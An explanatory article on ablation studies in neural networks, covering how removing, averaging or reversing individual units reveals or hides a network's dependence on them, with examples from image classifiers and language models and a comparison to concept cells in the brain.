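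However, a unit's selectivity often doesn't show which class depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. In networks it had not seen before, the program was right for only 38 per cent of units, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes. In another network, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and bottles of fizzy drink. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

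### Training a network to avoid selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether a network could have learned the task without selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded class selectivity.

"Selectivity considered harmful" (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested how changing the selectivity of units during training affects a network's accuracy. In a network trained on small photographs, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lower selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every network tested less accurate. The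 paper concluded that selective units are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance.

This is compatible with the damage Zhou and colleagues observed. A network that has developed a bed unit may need it to recognise bedrooms, even though another network could learn to recognise them without one.

The penalty also acted only on individual units. A network could satisfy it by spreading the information about a class over several units, as in the example where two units together revealed whether something was French. The class might still have a clear feature direction. Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks don't need to align such information with single units.

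Common training methods change this alignment too. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. When they applied it to the fifth layer, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage, and fewer of its units were interpretable. Although the task was the same, the network became more dependent on individual units in the fourth layer, where removing a single unit now did the most damage.

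### When removing a unit changes nothing

Removing a unit can have no effect even if the network uses it, because the network may have a copy of the unit or a backup that takes over when it fails. Suppose units A and B both respond to beds, and the network has to report whether a picture shows a bed. The table gives the result of removing the units under four arrangements.

| How the network works | Without A | Without B | Without both |
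|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | Works | Works | Fails |
| B becomes active only if A is silent | Works | Works | Fails |
| The network ignores A and uses B | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The network needs both units | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Removing A alone has the same result in the first three arrangements, although the network normally uses A in two of them. Removing B as well rules out the third arrangement but can't distinguish between the first two. To do that, a researcher has to measure B's activity while A is still working. B is a copy if it is already active then, and a backup if it becomes active only after A is removed.

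Morcos and colleagues found signs of such copying in networks trained with dropout. They reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by storing the same information in several places, but would make no more copies than it needed. To test this, they trained networks on digits with random labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising. The networks tolerated the loss of units up to about the fraction that dropout had removed during training, but beyond that their accuracy fell sharply. Removing only a few units would therefore have given the impression that the network hardly depended on them.

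A large model has too many combinations of units to check them all. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 units, which form more than 100 billion pairs and far more groups of three. As a shortcut, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another for each class, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy for that class the most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units had almost no effect.

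The network's ability to recognise a class depended on a group of units, even when one stood out. But a search that selects units by the damage their removal causes can miss interchangeable units, because removing only one of them does no damage.

### When removing a unit does damage

A positive result is more informative. If removing a unit makes a network worse at recognising bedrooms, and nothing else about the network has changed, then the network was using that unit. This doesn't show that the unit alone stores the network's information about bedrooms. In the last row of the table, removing either A or B is enough to cause failure. A researcher who tested only one of them might conclude that the concept was located there, and the conclusion would depend on which unit they tested.

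The damage may also come from how the researcher intervenes. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more harm than holding them at zero. One possible reason is that a selective unit is silent for most inputs, so zero is a normal value for it and its average is a rare one. Holding a bed-selective unit at its average gives the rest of the network a weak signal for beds in every picture, which adds false information as well as removing true information.

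Yona and colleagues reversed each unit's output in Qwen2.5-7B instead of silencing it. The reversed signal from the Obama unit may act as evidence against Obama in later layers, so setting the unit to zero would better test whether the model needs it. Reversal did not selectively damage recall for 69 of the 200 people, places and other entities. The model may have had copies or backups of the units for some of these, or the search may have picked the wrong unit.

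Most of the tested units are in the first few layers, where the model is still identifying what the words in the prompt refer to. The Obama unit may therefore help the model find its facts about Obama without storing them, as a library catalogue entry leads to a book. Plaut and McClelland's point that networks store knowledge in their connections makes this more plausible, because the facts could be stored in connections in much later layers. To test this, researchers could set the unit to zero and ask where "the 44th president of the United States" was born, without using Obama's name. If the model still answered correctly, that fact must be available without the unit.

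Niediek and colleagues propose a similar role for concept cells, as pointers to what a person knows about someone, most of which is stored in the cortex outside the MTL. When two concept cells fire together, they may reactivate both bodies of knowledge and strengthen the connections between them, until the new memory no longer needs the hippocampus. This would explain why K.C. kept most of his old knowledge and why H.M. couldn't learn who the hospital staff were. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also regard the cells as pointers, but favour theories in which recalling the details of an event always requires the hippocampus. On that view, a patient who lost these cells might still know that a birthday party had taken place but not remember who was there, as happened to H.M.
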